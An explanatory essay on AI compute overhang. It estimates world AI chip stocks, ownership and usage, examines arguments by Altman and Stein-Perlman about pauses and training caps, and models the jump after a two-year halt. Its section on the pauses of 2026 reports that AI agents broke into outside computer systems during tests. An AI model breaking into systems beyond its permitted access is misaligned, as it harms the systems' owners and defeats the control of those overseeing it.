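Any estimate of how many copies of a new AI system the world's chips could run assumes that the chips' owners would devote them to it. Nearly all of those chips are already in use, and how soon a new system could take them over depends on what they are being used for.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if chips go into service three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months.

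In November 2026 the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks had 15.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the AI computing in operation worldwide (90% range 30–78%), so the world total would be about 35 million (range 20–53 million). Extrapolating from past growth gives a similar total. Epoch AI thinks the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate a stock of 16 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 41 million by early November 2026.

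According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that much of Google's is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used 20–30% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included.

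### Idle, busy with other work, or serving AI customers

AI data centres draw on average 60–80% of the power they could use, because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. So some chips are idle at any given moment, though probably fewer than 20–40% of them, since a working chip often draws less than its maximum. Which chips are idle changes from hour to hour. An operator could start extra copies of a new system on them within minutes, but a training run needs the same chips for weeks.

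Uninstalled chips may be a larger reserve. On Epoch AI's assumptions, they amounted to 4–8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used together. These chips can't run anything until they have a building, power and a network. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months for this in the spring of 2025 and weeks by the end of the year.

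Most of the chips outside the leading laboratories are busy with other work. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. It says about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI computing power in mid-2025 for systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other chips generate images and sound, support research in biology or robotics, or run models from smaller developers. The owners could load a new system onto many of these chips within hours, but Meta would lose advertising income and Google would break contracts with its customers.

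A high enough price can overcome such obstacles. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the full payment were for Colossus 1, it would come to $5.70 per H100-hour. The actual price must be lower, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium.

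Chips that run AI models for customers would be the quickest to convert, because they already have suitable memory, software and connections. About half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents did this work in 2025. These chips count almost in full towards an overhang in the running sense, because the customers would probably want the better model. To use them for a larger training run, OpenAI would have to turn those customers away.

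### A hundredfold increase in 2020 and now

When Andy Jones warned of an overhang in July 2020, larger training runs were possible mainly because companies had the money to pay for them. Jones estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $5 million and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. The self-driving car company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

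Jones also thought that computing could become much cheaper. His figure for GPT-3 implied about $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day. A petaFLOP/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at one petaFLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. With gaming cards, the hardware for that much computation would have cost only $25. He strongly suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent such efficiency, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

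Two of the obstacles on his list were connecting the chips and getting enough of them. Connecting 500,000 chips for one run is much harder than connecting 500, and new methods for doing so might take more than a few months to test. Chips might also run short. GPT-3 had needed about 500 GPU-years, or 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. One company could have done a run a hundred times larger by buying a whole quarter's output, but several companies could not all have done so within months.

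The table compares that increase with a hundredfold increase over Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate. The costs in the last column assume $3 per H100-hour.

| | 100 times GPT-3, from 2020 | 100 times Grok 4, from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Chips | 50,000 V100s for a year | 20 million H100s for 73 days |
| Compared with supply | One quarter's data-centre sales by Nvidia | Over half of the world's estimated AI computing |
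| Cost | $0.5–1 billion | $105 billion |
| Compared with spending | About 1% of three companies' yearly budgets | About a tenth of the world's yearly capital spending on AI |

Even the increase that was affordable in 2020 did not come within months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 68 times as much computing as GPT-3. That December, Gemini 1.0 Ultra became the first model in Epoch AI's estimates to pass a hundred times. Nine months after his post, Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed in the overhang, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than he expected.

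Today a developer could train a model at a single site with about nine times the computation used for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would perform 4.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. But if the largest training run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, somebody has already carried out an unpublished run of about that size. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the largest site could exceed the current record about ninefold or only match it.

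### How soon could the leading laboratories use most AI computing?

OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Epoch AI extends these rates in a deliberately simple projection. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's stock, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the five leading developers start with 45% and grow at the same rates, they hold all of it in less than three years.

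Epoch AI considers the records behind these rates too short to establish a stable trend, so the direction is more certain than the date. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI computing, they can keep up fourfold growth only if the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

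This year's rise in chip rents suggests that owners leave little usable hardware idle, since an idle H100 in working order now costs its owner roughly $3 an hour in lost rent. Supply of new chips is also tight. Epoch AI attributes the limit on AI chips in 2025 to memory, which is still scarce, and to advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, increased its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, yet four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity in 2025. The November 2026 TOP500 list had a record low number of new machines, which is consistent with tight supply.

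The evidence is less clear on how many chips are unused for lack of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI also finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These figures don't count unused chips, only how quickly companies can build and how much more computing they get from each watt.

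### Altman's case against delay

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. He argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to learn and adapt. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* quotes his argument that an earlier AGI would probably lead to a slower takeoff because of "less of a compute overhang".

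This is Sandberg's argument turned into advice, but it holds mainly for the overhang in computing power for running AI. In early 2023 the most expensive training runs cost about $40 million, a trivial sum for the largest technology companies. If AGI had arrived then, almost all the room for larger training runs would still have been unused. Haste might therefore have reduced the running overhang but increased the training overhang. And if Byrnes is right that a single gaming computer could run a human-level AI, the running overhang is already so large that a few years' haste would make little difference.

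Obsolete adds that Altman undercut his own argument when he sought to expand the world's chip production. More chips do make it possible to run more copies of whatever system arrives. Altman could reply, in line with Christiano's argument, that chips already used for weaker models cause less of a shock than idle ones.

In the same post, though, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing used for new models, and said that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

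Opponents of a pause apply the overhang argument to a cap on the size of training runs. While the cap is in force, chip manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When it ends, developers can jump straight to a size they would otherwise have reached in steps, and safety researchers lose the chance to study the models in between.

### What a sudden jump requires

Zach Stein-Perlman examined this argument in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. A cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers suddenly find a way round it, and only if they can then largely catch up with where they would have been without the cap.

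A pause could end suddenly, though this is far from inevitable. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after alarming progress abroad. Repeal could bring the largest jump, because the government might also pool its country's chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide in advance what follows a cap. They could, for instance, raise it gradually or require safety tests of large runs.

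It is harder to judge how much developers would catch up after a pause. At one extreme, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it at once. At the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had done a training run of that size in 2018. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP should go better if they completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier.

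Better models also bring in the revenue, investment, skilled staff and usage data that further progress needs, and a pause would interrupt all of these. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) argues that chip production, research and the tools for large training runs all depend partly on demand from the leading laboratories. If that demand falls, manufacturers build less and fewer people enter the field, which leaves a smaller reserve at the end of the pause.

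*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also compares the time safety researchers would gain and lose through a pause. Suppose the last stretch before superhuman AI would take two years without a pause. Researchers would lose time with the most advanced models only if developers covered that stretch in much less than two years after the pause. If it still took two years, researchers would lose none of that time and would gain the length of the pause.

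One reader calculated that the jump would be enormous. He took Nvidia's 4090 gaming card to be four times as fast at running AI models as its predecessor, the 3090, and assumed three more such generations during a three-year pause:

- Hardware improves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64-fold.
- Algorithms improve by at least as much, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096-fold.
- Developers' willingness to spend doubles every year, which adds a factor of eight and brings the total to about 32,000.

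The assumption about hardware is far too generous, because Nvidia's gaming cards have come out roughly two years apart. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that gives a factor of about 90 over the same three years, or 700 with the growth in spending. A factor of 90 is still a large jump, though it is a forty-sixth of the reader's figure.

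He had a better argument about demand. A cap would probably cover only the largest training runs, and companies would still buy chips to run existing models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing already served customers and more than half of the world's was outside the leading laboratories, so a training cap would not remove most of the demand for chips, at least at first.

Investment could still fall because lenders and shareholders might well provide less money if they expected no better models for years. Expansion increasingly depends on outside finance, since the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, so funding may be able to fall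 somewhat before it limits expansion.

### A two-year halt in numbers

Suppose the largest training run stays the same size for two years. If the leading cluster becomes *g* times as fast each year and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the first run after the halt can be larger, in effective terms, by a factor of

*J* = (*g* × *a*)<sup>2</sup>.

The leading AI clusters became 2.5 times as fast each year from 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

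| Assumption | *g* | *a* | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows, algorithms stand still | 2.5 | 1 | 6.25-fold |
| Both continue | 2.5 | 3 | 56-fold |
| Both continue, lowest rate for algorithms | 2.5 | 1.8 | 20-fold |
| Both continue, highest rate for algorithms | 2.5 | 5.3 | 176-fold |
| Both slow down for lack of investment | 1.5 | 2 | 9-fold |
| Limits on chips stop hardware growth | 1 | 3 | 9-fold |

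The growth rate for algorithms matters slightly more than the one for hardware. The jump falls from 56-fold to 9-fold without hardware growth, and to 6.25-fold without better algorithms. The algorithm rate is also much less certain. It might fall during a cap, because researchers could no longer use very large runs to check which ideas work at scale.

The most important assumption is that developers can use the whole reserve at once. If progress resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, whatever the values of *g* and *a*. If developers take two years to catch up, they must make up the missing 56-fold and also match another 56-fold of normal growth, so their effective computing still grows 56-fold a year instead of the usual 7.5-fold. To prevent any faster progress, a government would have to raise the ceiling at about the old rate, and developers would then never make up the two years.

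A cap on training alone does nothing about an overhang of chips for running trained systems. One commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* thought that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight, and warned that such a cap leaves all the other chips in the world free to run copies. If the world's stock of chips triples every year, a system that arrives two years late will have nine times as many chips to run on. If better software also cuts the computing needed per copy to a third each year, those chips can run 81 times as many copies.

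Limits on chip production would reduce that figure to nine. Another commenter, under *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, favoured such limits because nobody can quickly make up for a chip factory that opens five years late. However, the limits would have to last, because the reserve of better algorithms keeps growing. They would also restrict everyone who needs the same chips for other work.

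### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers stopped some of their own work in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests:

- In August OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until the 28th, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
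- In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported.

A pause of two weeks creates almost no reserve. At the rates in the table's second row, hardware improves by about 4% in that time, and hardware and algorithms together by 8%. These pauses also stopped only particular kinds of work, so the companies could still use the chips for other experiments or for customers. Nebius raised its H100 price shortly after OpenAI's September announcement, so the pause caused no visible glut. This is weak evidence, though, because such a short pause was unlikely to put OpenAI's rented chips on the open market.

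In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more lasting slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI lists three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If the companies agreed on a slower but steady pace, no cap would suddenly end on a particular date. But hardware would still accumulate unless the agreement also covered chips.

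Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needs to "pace the frontier". This fits Altman's 2023 remark about slowing down at critical junctures, but is harder to reconcile with his argument that an earlier AGI means less of an overhang. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. This is an argument for leaving the timing to each company, and it does not depend on spare hardware.
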